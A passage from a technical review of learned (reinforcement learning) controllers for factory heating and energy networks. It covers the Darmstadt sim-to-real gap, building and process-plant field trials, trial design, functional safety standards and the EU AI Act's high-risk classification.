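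Energy totals are also a weak check on supply temperature. In a hypothetical network that uses 500 kWh of heat a day, cooling all the water in a 2,000-litre buffer store by 2.6 K would release only about 6 kWh, or just over 1% of the day's heat. That 2.6 K is the difference between the learned controller's simulated and real shortfalls. A simulator could therefore match daily gas and electricity use almost perfectly and still get the supply temperature wrong by several degrees. Errors at different times can also cancel out in a total.

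The most useful check would validate the simulator under the learned controller's way of running the plant. During the earlier calibration, the researchers validated it only under the conventional rules, which do not produce the constant charging and discharging later seen with the learned controller. The 5% error they found is therefore weak evidence of how accurate the simulator is under the learned controller.

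A developer could therefore calibrate the simulator in rounds: train a controller, run it on the plant for a few supervised hours, add the new measurements to the calibration data and train again. Each round would improve the simulator in the conditions that the controller creates, but would also require more engineering work and more training in a simulator that is slow because it has to calculate sudden switching and gradual heating together.

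*AI control improves energy efficiency in industrial cooling* (2026), a report on a related Darmstadt project, describes the group's general practice. Lademann, who coordinated the project, says a simulated copy of the plant must behave stably in a variety of scenarios before the controller moves to the real installation. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but it is not enough, because the controller in the heating-network test was stable in simulation and still let the water get too cold.

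### What three temperature sensors can miss

The controller also cannot observe the full state of the plant, a problem known as partial observability that would remain even with a perfect simulator. In this network, the main unknown is how much heat the active store contains.

Imagine a store that is 3 metres tall and holds 3,000 litres. Water at 80 °C floats on water at 50 °C, with a sharp boundary between them. Three sensors sit 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 metres above the bottom. If they show 50, 50 and 80 °C, the boundary lies somewhere between the middle and the top sensor:

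| Height of the boundary | Sensor readings, bottom to top | Hot water | Usable heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below 2.5 m | 50, 50, 80 °C | 500 litres | About 17 kWh |
| Just above 1.5 m | 50, 50, 80 °C | 1,500 litres | About 52 kWh |

The controller receives the same readings in both cases, although one store contains three times as much usable heat as the other. It might plan to draw heat from the store for an hour but run out after 20 minutes. Good layering makes the store more useful but worsens this problem, because a sharp boundary between layers can move a long way without passing a sensor.

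More sensors would help. The controller could also use the recent past. If the store was empty an hour ago and has since received 40 kWh, a program can estimate what it now contains. This requires either a separate estimator, which many MPC systems also use, or a neural network that receives several past measurements:

$$a_t=\pi(o_t,\,o_{t-1},\,\dots,\,o_{t-k})$$

where $o_t$ is what the sensors measure at step $t$ and $k$ is the number of earlier steps. The Darmstadt controller's published inputs contain current values and the CHP runtimes, but no record of past heat flows into or out of the store.

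Real sensors can also be inaccurate or fail. If a temperature sensor read 2 °C too high, the controller would treat water at 68 °C as having reached a target of 70 °C. The rules depend on sensors too, but an engineer can see which sensor triggers each rule and correct its threshold. A neural network uses many readings at once, so the effect of one faulty sensor is harder to predict. Most factories would have more trouble with this than the ETA Research Factory, which measures every important energy flow.

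### How much a three-day test can show

The three-day test included 1,440 control decisions but far fewer independent events. With only one CHP unit in use and an average run of 10.8 hours, there was time for about six complete runs, so one unusually long run could change the average considerably. Because the test covered three days of one season, it provides almost no evidence about weekly patterns, sensor failures or gradual wear.

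The starting temperatures also differed, because the researchers could not reset the stores to the same state before each test. In a network that uses 500 kWh of heat a day, an extra 100 kWh in storage at the start would cover 6.7% of the demand over three days, but only 0.2% over 90 days. The two controllers' operating costs on the real plant differed by less than 4%, so unequal starting temperatures could have caused the difference. Dividing the cost by the energy supplied corrects for the length of a test, but not necessarily for heat already in storage when it began.

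The cost result is therefore best read as a tie. The difference in supply temperature is more convincing, because it was large and any extra heat at the start would have faded over the three days. Running the same scenario several times with each controller would show how much the results vary by chance. The researchers could also replay the same three days in the simulator, starting from the measured temperatures. The difference between the replay and the real test would directly measure the simulator's error.

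Another limitation is that the test took place in a research factory. Lademann and colleagues expect further technical, organizational and economic difficulties at a working site, where a failed experiment could stop production. In some ways, the controller had unusually good conditions. The network was extensively measured, the weather had little influence, and people who know the plant's control software made the simulator. A typical factory would probably have a less accurate simulator.

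### Model predictive and market-based control on the same network

The experiment was part of a larger comparison, *Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, which *Advances in Applied Energy* has accepted. *Supplementary Material* (Lademann, Clement and colleagues, 2026) contains data from simulated and real experiments with three advanced controllers on this heating network: reinforcement learning, MPC and market-based control.

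In market-based control, small programs trade heat on behalf of the machines. According to *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, the programs trade in a local double auction, where sellers offer heat and buyers bid for it at the same time. In *Supplementary Material*, Borst (2024) published software for an earlier Darmstadt dissertation on market-based control in linked heating and cooling networks.

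The CHP unit from the two-hour example shows how such an auction could work. It burns €100 of gas to make 1 MWh of electricity and 1 MWh of heat. If the electricity is worth €70, the unit can offer its heat for €30, compared with about €44 for heat from the boiler. If storing that heat is expected to save €35 later, the store would buy from the CHP unit but not from the boiler. If the electricity is worth only €30, the CHP unit's heat price rises to €70, so the boiler supplies any heat that consumers need immediately and the store buys nothing. Prices therefore influence the dispatch without any training, although the store still needs a way to estimate the value of future heat.

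A comparison with MPC could help locate the fault. MPC replans from new measurements, so it can correct some of its model's errors. If MPC also let the water get too cold, the problem would probably lie in the assumptions about the network that both controllers share. If it kept the water warm enough, the learned strategy or its training would be the more likely cause.

Lademann and colleagues compare the learned controller only with the rules, which it did not improve on in this test. Their figures therefore don't show whether MPC or an auction would have done better. The closest real-plant evidence for MPC outside Darmstadt is Fallmann and colleagues' 14-day trial at a food-processing plant, where efficiency rose and switching fell. The two trials are not directly comparable because the plants, baselines and durations differ.

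The Darmstadt group has also made its data and control software public, so others can continue the work. The data include heat and electricity demand, prices, emissions and production modes, recorded every 60 seconds from August 2024 to December 2025. Such openness is unusual. *Measure the Sim-to-Real Gap* (2026), a study of learned control for connected devices, points out that much of the research uses custom simulators, so other groups cannot reproduce it without access to the original simulator.

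### Ranzau's earlier work

A learned controller had already run equipment at the factory before the 2026 test. Heiko Ranzau's doctoral thesis, *Application of Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Operational Optimization of Industrial Energy Supply Systems* (2025), includes a deployment there. Lademann and colleagues credit the thesis with methods for improving the transfer from simulation to the real system. Ranzau published the program code with selected results in *Anwendung von DRL zur Betriebsoptimierung industrieller Energieversorgungssysteme* (2024).

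The thesis makes the later result more informative because it shows that the gap at Darmstadt was not due to inexperience or ignorance of the problem. The researchers had several years of experience, their own simulation library and an earlier deployment at the same site, yet none of the simulated saving appeared in the real test. Lademann and colleagues do not state which of Ranzau's methods, if any, they used in the 2026 controller, so the test cannot show whether those methods work.

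### Training on many versions of the plant

Calibration looks for the single best model. An alternative from robotics, called domain randomization, accepts that the model will be wrong and trains the controller on many versions of it. In each episode, the program draws the uncertain values $\theta$ at random from a distribution $p(\theta)$, and training looks for the policy with the best average result:

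$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p(\theta)}\big[J(\pi;\theta)\big]\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\max_\pi\;J(\pi;\hat\theta)$$

In this formula, $J$ is the total reward.

Suppose a store cools by 0.1 °C a minute when no unit is heating it, and the simulator assumes that heat from a CHP unit arrives after 10 minutes. A controller trained in that simulator can learn to start the unit at 71 °C and just meet a target of 70 °C. If the real delay is 30 minutes, the temperature falls to 68 °C. A controller trained on delays between 5 and 30 minutes would learn to start the unit earlier, perhaps at 73 °C. It would then meet the target on the real plant, but would keep the store slightly warmer than necessary when the delay is short.

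The method works only if the range of random values covers the real plant. If calibrated values are at the edge of their limits, it may not. A very wide range may make the controller too cautious to save much money, because it has to handle plants that do not exist. No range of heat-loss values can represent effects missing from the equations, such as layers that mix when the flow reverses.

The published description of the Darmstadt controller mentions random starting temperatures and varied demand but no random changes to the equipment, so it provides no evidence for or against making such changes. The controller by Kirsch and colleagues performed well in a simulation that differed from its training model. That is encouraging, but it was not a test on real equipment.

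In *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance*, Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon (2025) address the same problem in electricity networks. They observe that controllers fail on real networks because simulators often ignore battery losses or assume perfect sensors. Their method needs no prior knowledge of the physical system. It uses a classifier, a program that learns during operation to tell simulated data from real data. Such a classifier can detect where the simulator is least realistic, so that the controller relies less on what it learned there. A factory heating network would be a harder case, because its temperatures change slowly and so provide fewer distinct examples each day.

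### Learning from plant records

Lademann and colleagues plan to investigate offline reinforcement learning, which learns from plant records. These records contain the real delays, losses and sensor errors, so nobody has to write equations for these effects.

Learning from a plant's records is difficult because they mostly show what its rules did. Under the temperature rules described earlier, a CHP unit starts when the top of the store falls below 72 °C, so the records contain thousands of starts at about 72 °C and hardly any at 65 °C or 80 °C. An agent has to estimate the value of these unfamiliar actions, and ordinary Q-learning makes the estimates worse because it always selects the action with the highest estimate. Trying an overestimated action would normally expose the error, but an agent that learns only from records can't try it.

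Offline methods therefore discourage actions that differ too much from the recorded ones. A simple version is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\Big[Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)-\beta\,d\big(\pi(s),\,a_D(s)\big)\Big]$$

where $D$ is the set of records, $a_D(s)$ the action that the plant took in state $s$, $d$ the difference between the two actions and $\beta$ the weight on caution. With a high $\beta$, the controller copies the old rules and saves almost nothing. With a low one, it trusts its guesses. Good records would contain a variety of actions in similar conditions, which a plant that has followed one set of rules for years cannot provide.

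Darmstadt is better placed than most sites to train a controller from operating records, because its network has run under the old rules and three advanced controllers. But three days under one controller provide only 1,440 decisions, whereas the simulated training by Kohne and colleagues covered the equivalent of about 1.4 million. In the near future, records may be more useful for correcting a simulator than for replacing it. Ponse and colleagues found that little of the general research on reinforcement learning had reached applied energy studies, and offline learning was one of the gaps.

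### Learning on the running plant

The most direct way to close the gap is to let the controller keep learning on the real network. Lademann and colleagues consider this feasible at their site but say it would need safe exploration and an algorithm that learns from little data. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* names the same obstacles for buildings.

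Both problems are serious here. The controller makes only 480 decisions a day, and the three-hour minimum runtime limits each CHP unit to fewer than eight trial starts a day. A controller could therefore need months on the plant to learn what it can learn in a simulator in hours. A production manager would not accept those months with the present fallback, which lets the middle of the buffer store fall to 45 °C before it intervenes. Online learning would need a second limit close to the supply target, which would leave the agent less room to explore.

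Starting with a controller from the simulator would shorten the process. Engineers could also restrict what the agent may change, for example by letting it adjust the temperature at which a CHP unit starts by up to 2 °C but not choose which units run. The agent would then have only a few values to learn, and its mistakes would have a limited effect, but the restriction would give up most of the possible saving from better use of the store.

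Some evidence from buildings suggests that a controller can learn without a detailed model. Moshari, Javanroodi and Nik (2026), in *Real-world deployment of model-free reinforcement learning for energy control*, developed such a system and ran it in several occupied buildings that use district heating. Learning is less risky in buildings than in factories, because rooms cool slowly and a slightly cold room does not stop a production line.

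## Field trials and deployments in buildings, district heating and process plants

There appears to be no published case of a production factory running its multi-source energy network with a learned controller. Besides the Darmstadt tests, the only real-world industrial case that Lademann and colleagues cited in May 2026 was a 2022 study of battery control in a scale-model factory. A brief search found no others, though a company may run such a controller without publishing anything about it.

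The closest evidence comes from trials in buildings and on single units in process plants. In buildings, learned controllers have run heating and cooling equipment for months at a time. Both kinds of trial test how well learned control handles real sensors, slow temperature changes and equipment faults, but most involve a simpler decision than dispatch in a factory.

### Five trials in buildings

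*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes two trials by Google DeepMind and Trane, a supplier of building management systems. One took place at a university and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose settings for the chillers, cooling towers and pumps.

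At Lund University, Moshari and colleagues ran their district-heating controller for a full heating season, without any training beforehand.

*Real building implementation of a deep reinforcement learning controller* (Silvestri, Coraci and colleagues, 2024) describes a much smaller ETH Zurich project. The controller operated one valve, which sets the flow of cold water through the ceiling of a 23 m² office.

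Two other studies compared reinforcement learning with MPC in homes. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested both on the heat pump of an occupied house in Indiana. They count only 43 days of earlier peer-reviewed field tests of reinforcement learning in homes, 30 of them from a single study.

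*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) used four electrical installations in Brussels that reproduce those of houses. The batteries, solar panels and grid connections were real, while electric heaters stood in for the household appliances and the car charger.

| Trial | Length | Compared with | Result for the learned controller |
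|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial cooling, Luo and colleagues | 3 months at each site | Rules tuned before the trial | 9% and 13% less energy |
| District heating, Moshari and colleagues | One heating season | The previous year; several earlier years | 7.9% and 29.7% less heating energy |
| Office cooling, Silvestri and colleagues | 2 months | The best of three sets of rules | 68% better temperature control, no extra energy |
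| House heating, Mulayim and colleagues | 1 month each for learning and MPC | The occupants' usual thermostat schedule | 20.9% less energy (MPC: 18.1% less) |
| Home batteries and car charging, Ruddick and colleagues | 48 days | Rules, MPC and a decision tree | 25.5% higher cost |

### What the savings depend on

The two district-heating figures differ almost fourfold although they describe the same season. The 7.9% is probably low because it is relative to the previous year, which was warmer and should have needed less heat. The 29.7% is relative to several earlier years, and the buildings or their use may have changed since then.

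Moshari and colleagues also corrected for weather with analysis of covariance (ANCOVA). In its simplest form, this method fits the equation

$$E_d=\alpha+\beta\,T_d+\delta\,L_d+\varepsilon_d$$

where $E_d$ is the heat used on day $d$, $T_d$ is the outdoor temperature, $L_d$ is 1 if the learned controller was running and 0 if it was not, and $\varepsilon_d$ is the unexplained remainder. The value of $\delta$ is the change in heat use that outdoor temperature does not explain. If someone repaired a leaking valve in the same summer that the controller arrived, the benefit of that repair would also end up in $\delta$.

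Much of the saving in the Indiana house came from keeping it colder. The average indoor temperature was 19.9 °C under the usual schedule, 19.1 °C under MPC and 18.3 °C under the learned controller. Mulayim and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so that letting the house cool down would not count as a saving. The saving fell to 8.0% for the learned controller and 11.3% for MPC. MPC now ranked ahead of the learned controller, the reverse of the first analysis, but the difference was not statistically significant in either analysis. The equivalent in a factory would be a lower gas bill achieved by supplying cooler water.

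The office trial shows that a controller's benefits in practice may differ from those predicted in simulation. In simulation, the learned controller used 15–50% less energy than the three sets of rules and reduced temperature violations by 25%. In the real office, it kept the temperature much closer to the permitted range of 22–24 °C, but the study does not report an energy saving.

The commercial cooling savings are more convincing because the trials compared the two controllers over the same months. Luo and colleagues expect larger savings at an average plant because Trane had tuned its rules while preparing the sites. However, the reinforcement learning controller saved less in hot weather and at high load, when most of the equipment has to run anyway. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons. Savings over a full year could be lower because hot days account for a large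 share of cooling energy.

### The cost of learning on a live site

Before the Brussels test, the learned controllers had trained by imitating three months of rule-based operation. They kept learning on the real equipment, but each ran in its house for only 12 days, or 1,152 decisions. Over those days, costs were about €10.80 higher per house than with the other methods.

Ruddick and colleagues estimate that if this gap closed steadily over two years, learning would cost about €334 per house in total. They suggest that this could be less than the engineering cost of MPC, but add that learning would cost more at industrial sites, where energy bills are higher. The frozen-food factory's annual bill is €4.63 million, so an excess of 25.5% that shrank steadily to zero over two years would cost about €1.2 million. This is nearly four times the annual saving the learned controllers achieved in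 simulation, so a factory would have good reason to train the controller in a simulator first.

More training might not have closed the gap in Brussels. The controllers used a discount factor of 0.7 with 15-minute steps, so a saving one hour later counted for 24% of its value, and one four hours later for 0.3%. A controller with these settings is barely rewarded for charging a battery at midday for use in the evening. The reward also left out the charge for peak power, although the final bill included it.

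The results of the other three methods were within 0.6% of each other. The rules only stored surplus solar power and charged the car as soon as it arrived, yet they did about as well as an MPC program that used the next day's electricity prices. A simulated MPC with perfect foresight would have cost about €138–140 for the 48 days, compared with €172.80 for the real one, so there was room to improve.

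Software errors explain part of MPC's poor result. In one case, the program set the battery's output without accounting for a car that had just started charging, which caused an expensive peak. Reproducing three such errors in simulation raised MPC's cost from €157.80 to €165, about halfway to the measured cost. The test results therefore reflect how the four methods were programmed as well as the methods themselves.

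A search program built the decision tree from simulations using data from January to March, but the test ran from April to June. In one house, the tree charged the battery from midnight until the afternoon, which may have made sense in winter but meant buying unnecessary electricity in the sunnier months. A factory controller would face similar seasonal changes, as well as changes in production.

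### Learning from logged data

The commercial cooling project had no accurate simulator, so its controller had to learn from plant data. It started with less than a year of records from when the plant ran on its existing rules. Under those rules the actions had nearly always been the same, so the neural networks learned to predict energy use from the weather and the load alone. Their predictions fitted the records well but were useless for choosing an action.

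Luo and colleagues detected this with tests based on engineering knowledge. At one site, for example, two chillers used more power than one when the cooling load was about 700 kW, but less when it was about 2,800 kW. They changed the number of chillers in the network's input and checked whether its prediction moved in the right direction. They ran a few dozen such tests and relied on them more than on the average prediction error when deciding whether to deploy a new version.

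Choosing the inputs more carefully solved much of the problem. The researchers also stopped training on the records of rule-based control. The learned controller's own data was about a tenth the size but more useful, because it contained many different actions.

The cooling controller also accounted for its own uncertainty. The researchers trained several networks from different random starting points and measured how much their predictions differed. In each step, the program usually chose

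$$a_t=\arg\min_a\;\mu_E(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_E(a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_c(a)+\alpha\,\sigma_c(a)\le u$$

where $\mu_E$ is the average prediction of energy use, $\sigma_E$ is the spread between the networks, $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the same quantities for a measurement that must stay below the limit $u$, and $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the networks predict 100 kW for one action with a spread of 1 kW, and 95 kW for another with a spread of 10 kW. With $\alpha=1$, the scores are 101 and 105, so the program chooses the first action. Occasionally it did the reverse and favoured uncertain actions, in order to collect data about them. It retrained the networks every day.

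DeepThermal, a system for coal-fired power plants that Chinese researchers described in 2021, relies more heavily on old records. It uses them to build a simulator of the combustion process, then trains a controller on both real and simulated data. Training gives less weight to simulated situations that the records do not support, to keep the controller from exploiting errors in the simulator. The developers reported using the system at four plants. It tries to burn coal efficiently in one boiler, a narrower task than choosing among several energy sources.

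### Safeguards and what still went wrong

All the trials with published safeguards kept conventional controls that could override or limit the learned controller. In the cooling trials, the building management system checked each action before passing it to the equipment and could return to the old rules at any time. The office controller handed over to the building's default control if it failed or lost its connection. In the Indiana house, a fixed limit prevented both controllers from setting the thermostat below 17 °C.

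Such a limit can prevent damage without ensuring good service. The occupants of the house reported discomfort three times under the learned controller, twice when the house was at 18 °C, above the limit. The Darmstadt fallback has the same weakness.

Luo and colleagues had to specify 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements, many of which the facility managers had never had to express precisely. Some combinations of limits left the controller with no permitted action, so engineers had to find out which limits were really necessary. The learned controller stayed within the measurement limits about as often as the rule-based controller did.

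The Brussels installations used OptLayerPolicy, the safety layer that combines projection with a fallback rule. It checked all four controllers every five seconds to keep each house below its grid limit of 9.2 kW. The houses still exceeded the limit at times, by a total of 594 Wh with learning, 408 Wh with the rules and 27 Wh with the decision tree. This happened partly because the batteries delivered less power at low charge than assumed in the safety layer, in ways not described in the manufacturers' documents, and partly because measurements from different devices arrived at slightly different times.

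The safety layer also used the wrong kind of power at first. It added up active power, $P$, which does useful work. A circuit breaker responds to current, which depends on apparent power:

$$S=\sqrt{P^2+Q^2}$$

Here $Q$ is reactive power, which flows back and forth between the grid and some equipment. With 8.7 kW of active and 3 kvar of reactive power, a house already reaches 9.2 kVA. One main breaker tripped before the researchers corrected the formula. Electric motors draw reactive power too, so a factory's safety layer would need the same correction.

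Many failures had little to do with the control method. In the Indiana house, faults in outside software or the measuring system interrupted the learned controller five times, for about seven days in total. Mulayim and colleagues warn that a lost command is especially harmful to a controller that is still learning. If the program records that it raised the thermostat but the command never arrived, the controller learns that raising the thermostat has no effect. They recommend reading the setting back from the device before using the data.

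### Process plants and company-reported savings

Learned controllers have also run parts of working process plants. Yokogawa, a Japanese automation company, reported in 2022 that its reinforcement learning controller had operated a distillation column for 35 days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. In 2023, it announced that the plant had adopted the controller for regular use. This is evidence that a production site will accept learned control, but a distillation column is a single unit with a fixed purpose. The announcements, like the description of DeepThermal, are too old to show whether the systems were still running in 2026.

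Evonik's COMPAS system is better counted as model-based advice than as reinforcement learning, which Evonik's November 2026 description does not mention. The company's subsidiary Oxeno uses COMPAS at chemical plants in Marl and Antwerp. Engineers simulated more than a million operating states and trained fast models to reproduce the results. The models recommend efficient settings, and the operators decide whether to use them. In the first applications, steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%.

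In June 2026, RLCore announced a continually learning controller for water and wastewater plants, with claimed savings of 15–25% in energy and chemicals, according to Water Online's *RLCore Unveils RLTune*. Company figures like these are hard to compare with research results, such as the 9% and 13% from the cooling trials, without knowing how many plants they cover, for how long, and what controlled those plants before.

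### What carries over to a factory's energy network

The building trials resemble a factory network in that temperatures change slowly and, in most trials, the controller adjusts set points. In the Indiana house, the learned controller changed only the thermostat setting, and the heat pump's own electronics controlled its operation. This is similar to supervisory control in a factory, and in both cases the equipment may not respond as intended. The house's thermostat measured a different temperature from the one the controller used, and it often stopped the heating too early.

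The district-heating result from the Lund study may be useful for sites with CHP units. The water returning from the buildings was 3.85 °C cooler than before, which means they extracted more heat from each litre. At Darmstadt, the water returning to the CHP units must not exceed 65 °C, so cooler return water would give the operator more freedom to run them. But the Lund controller managed demand and did not choose which source supplied the heat.

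That choice is the main element missing from the building trials. In the cooling trials, the reward was the negative of the energy used, so the controller never had to weigh gas against electricity or decide when to sell power. Luo and colleagues used hand-written rules to decide how many chillers to run, which was the decision closest to dispatch, because chillers could start or stop only once every two hours and the learned model predicted only 15 minutes ahead. A CHP unit with a three-hour minimum runtime would be even harder to schedule with such a model.

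The Brussels test is the closest to factory dispatch in economic terms, because it included day-ahead prices, storage, sales to the grid and a charge for peak power. Reinforcement learning also performed worst in this trial. The short training time and low discount factor may explain that result, so the trial does not rule out better performance. However, the successes in cooling and heating do not show that reinforcement learning can handle this kind of problem.

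Comfort limits are also more forgiving than production limits. A standard comfort formula predicted that an average of 14% of people would be dissatisfied under the learned controller in Indiana. Practitioners usually accept up to 10%, but people can tolerate the extra discomfort for a month.

The Indiana study also includes a rare estimate of engineering effort. Mulayim and colleagues judge that another house would take nine days of work for MPC and six for learning, including four days in each case for sensors and connections. Developing the learning method for the first house took about 45 days, using infrastructure that the MPC project had already built. The learning controller also contained a simple physical model and planned ahead much as MPC does, so the estimate is of little use for judging methods that need a detailed simulator.

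### What field results can hide

If two controllers are tested in different weather, one can appear to save energy when it does not. Suppose a cooling plant uses 100 kW in mild hours and 200 kW in hot hours, whichever controller is running. If the learned controller runs for 60 mild and 40 hot hours, it averages 140 kW. If the rule-based controller runs for 40 mild and 60 hot hours, it averages 160 kW. The learned controller then appears to save 12.5%, but only because it ran in milder weather.

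Luo and colleagues avoided this by comparing only hours with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load. They sorted the hours into groups and averaged the differences, with more weight for the more common conditions:

$$\widehat{\Delta}=\sum_b w_b\left(\bar E_b^{\text{rules}}-\bar E_b^{\text{learned}}\right)$$

Here $\bar E_b$ is the average energy use in group $b$, and $w_b$ is the share of time spent in those conditions. In the example, both differences are zero, so the estimated saving is zero. In a factory, the groups would also have to reflect what the plant is producing.

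Excluding days when a system didn't run normally can hide the cost of unreliability. The Brussels study discarded 19 of its 67 test days because of faults such as tripped breakers, a server restart and an unresponsive battery. The Indiana study left out days with less than 20 hours of operation. Both choices are reasonable for comparing control methods, but an operator still has to pay for energy on the excluded days.

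Short trials also leave wide margins of error. The learned controller's 20.9% saving in Indiana has a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 38%, based on 23 usable days. The MPC data came from early 2023 and the learned controller's data from early 2025, so the interval may not fully capture the uncertainty from differences between the two winters.

Unpublished failures make the problem worse. Suppose 20 plants each test a controller that has no real effect, and random differences between test periods typically change the result by 8% in either direction. The five best results will show an average saving of about 10%. If only those five are published, readers will be misled even if every report is honest.

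### A trial design for a factory

The cooling trials switched between the learned controller and the rules every day, so both ran in similar weather. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch because the plant was still responding to the previous controller's decisions. The Brussels study rotated its four controllers among the four houses every day, until each of the 24 possible arrangements had occurred twice. It also fully charged every home battery before each switch, so no controller started with an empty one.

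A factory with a large heat store would need to run each controller for longer periods. Heat that one controller stores on Tuesday evening can reduce the other's gas bill on Wednesday, and two hours may not be enough to remove this effect. Switching controllers weekly would reduce the effect and give each controller a full cycle of weekdays and weekends. Randomizing the order within each pair of weeks would keep the switches from matching a regular pattern in production.

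Where the operator cannot reset the store, the analysis can correct the cost of each period:

$$C^{\text{corrected}}=C-v\,(H_{\text{end}}-H_{\text{start}})$$

where $H$ is the heat in the store and $v$ is its value. If a controller starts with 1 MWh in the store and leaves it empty, and replacing that heat in a boiler costs €44, the correction adds €44 to its bill.

Peak charges need separate treatment because the utility bills only the highest peak of the billing period. If the rule-based controller causes a high peak one week, the learned controller can draw the same power the next week at no extra cost. Ruddick and colleagues therefore calculated each controller's peak separately and charged for it in proportion to the number of days that controller had run.

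The trial should also compare deep reinforcement learning with the best realistic alternative. At a minimum, engineers could tune the existing rules first, as Trane did. Adding a third controller, such as MPC, would show whether the plant needs learning or only better optimization. Hours under the fallback controller should count towards the result of whichever controller triggered it, and the operator should report supply temperatures, production and equipment starts alongside the cost. Deciding on the analysis before the trial and publishing whatever the result would reduce the bias from unpublished failures.

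The necessary length depends on the expected saving, $\delta$, and on how much the weekly cost varies after correction for weather and production, $\sigma$. A standard approximation for the number of weeks under each controller is

$$n\approx 16\left(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\right)^2$$

If corrected costs vary by 5% from week to week, detecting a 7% saving like the one simulated for the frozen-food factory would take about eight weeks under each controller, or nearly four months in total. Detecting a 3% saving would take about 44 weeks under each, or more than a year and a half. Both estimates assume that the weeks are independent and that the trial needs an 80% chance of detecting a real saving at the usual 5% significance level.

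## Safety standards, law, cybersecurity and operator acceptance

Before a factory can test a learned controller in operation, its engineers have to make sure that a bad decision by the controller cannot injure anyone. Process plants can already do this because they keep the equipment that prevents accidents separate from the controls that run the plant efficiently. This separation makes it easier to allow a learned controller, but it does not prevent expensive failures that endanger no one.

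### Separating optimization from protection

Two international standards, IEC 61508 and IEC 61511, describe the usual approach to safety functions, which detect a dangerous condition and bring the equipment to a safe state. IEC 61508 covers safety functions that rely on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same principles to process plants. On a steam boiler, for example, one function cuts off the gas if the pressure or temperature gets too high, and another does so if the flame goes out. Mechanical devices such as relief valves provide further protection.

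Safety functions have to work whatever the supervisory controller does, so they normally have their own sensors, logic and shut-off valves, which the supervisory controller cannot override. If a learned controller requests full output from a boiler that is already too hot, the safety system still shuts the boiler down.

The safety layers that researchers add to learned controllers run as ordinary control software, often using the same sensors as the policy, so they are not safety functions in this sense. Under IEC 61511, engineers may assume that ordinary controls make an accident at most ten times less likely, however well those controls work in tests.

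The standards grade safety functions by how reliable they are. For a function that rarely has to act, the grade depends on the probability that it fails when needed, $P$. If the plant reaches the dangerous condition $D$ times a year, the expected number of accidents per year is

$$f = D\times P$$

Suppose a boiler's overheating cut-out fails once in every 200 times it is needed ($P=0.005$). If the boiler overheats once in ten years under the old control rules, the expected accident rate is one in 2,000 years. If it overheats once a year under a learned controller, the rate rises tenfold to one in 200 years, even though the cut-out is as reliable as before. Engineers should therefore review the plant's hazard analysis before changing the supervisory controller, and count how often the protective devices act during a trial.

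### Failures that safety functions do not prevent

Safety functions protect against hazards such as overpressure, overheating and unburned gas. Many of the ways in which a dispatch controller can fail never reach those limits:

| Failure | Example | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Lost production | The supply water is too cool for a process | A fallback limit close to the temperature the process needs |
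| Excess wear | A CHP unit starts several times a day | Minimum runtimes and a daily limit on starts |
| Demand charges | Several electric units run at full power together | An import limit below the previous peak |
| Repeated fallback | Control keeps switching between the policy and the old rules | A lockout until an engineer has reviewed the cause |

These failures can quickly cancel out savings. If a site pays €120 a year for each kilowatt of its peak import, a single quarter-hour that raises that peak by 500 kW costs €60,000. That is nearly a fifth of the €320,000 that the best agents saved in the frozen-food factory simulation.

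In the Darmstadt design, the learned controller resumes automatically after a fallback, so it may cause the same problem and trigger another fallback. A lockout after two or three fallbacks in a day would be simple to program.

### Standards for AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), usually known as TR 5469, describes functional safety risks and methods for AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. It is a technical report, so it provides information but sets no requirements.

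A learned dispatch controller fits the second case. This is convenient for an operator, because the conventional safety functions must be shown to work but the neural network does not need certification. The first case is much harder, because a plant that let a learned controller decide when to shut down an overheating boiler would need evidence about rare events that ordinary training and testing hardly cover.

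A successor, TS 22440, is being prepared in three parts. Part 1 will set requirements for the same three cases, for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to its entry from the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples, and voting on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* project page. None of the parts appears to have been published by early December 2026, so operators still have to rely on IEC 61508 and IEC 61511.

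### When the EU AI Act applies

The EU's AI Act sets extra requirements for high-risk AI systems, including risk management, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two ways a system can be classified as high-risk. The first covers AI in products that already need a third-party safety assessment under certain EU laws, which could include a neural network in a boiler's pressure protection. The second covers listed uses, such as AI as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or heating.

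McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's summary of the draft, lists three conditions for a system on this second route. The system must be a safety component and serve the management and operation of the listed infrastructure, and the organization using it must be a "critical entity", a status that national authorities assign under a separate EU directive.

Most factories that supply energy only to themselves probably lack this status. Some could have it for other reasons, since the directive also covers large-scale food production. It is less clear whether heat a factory makes for its own use counts as "supply". None of the examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of its AI Act help service, concerns a factory's own network.

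A controller that only minimizes cost should also fail the first condition, because the draft excludes systems that optimize performance, efficiency or cost without directly protecting the infrastructure. The closest example on the Commission's page is software that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid. Its errors could cause poor dispatch and even affect grid stability, but the Commission does not consider it high-risk because the link to harm is indirect. By contrast, the page classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown.

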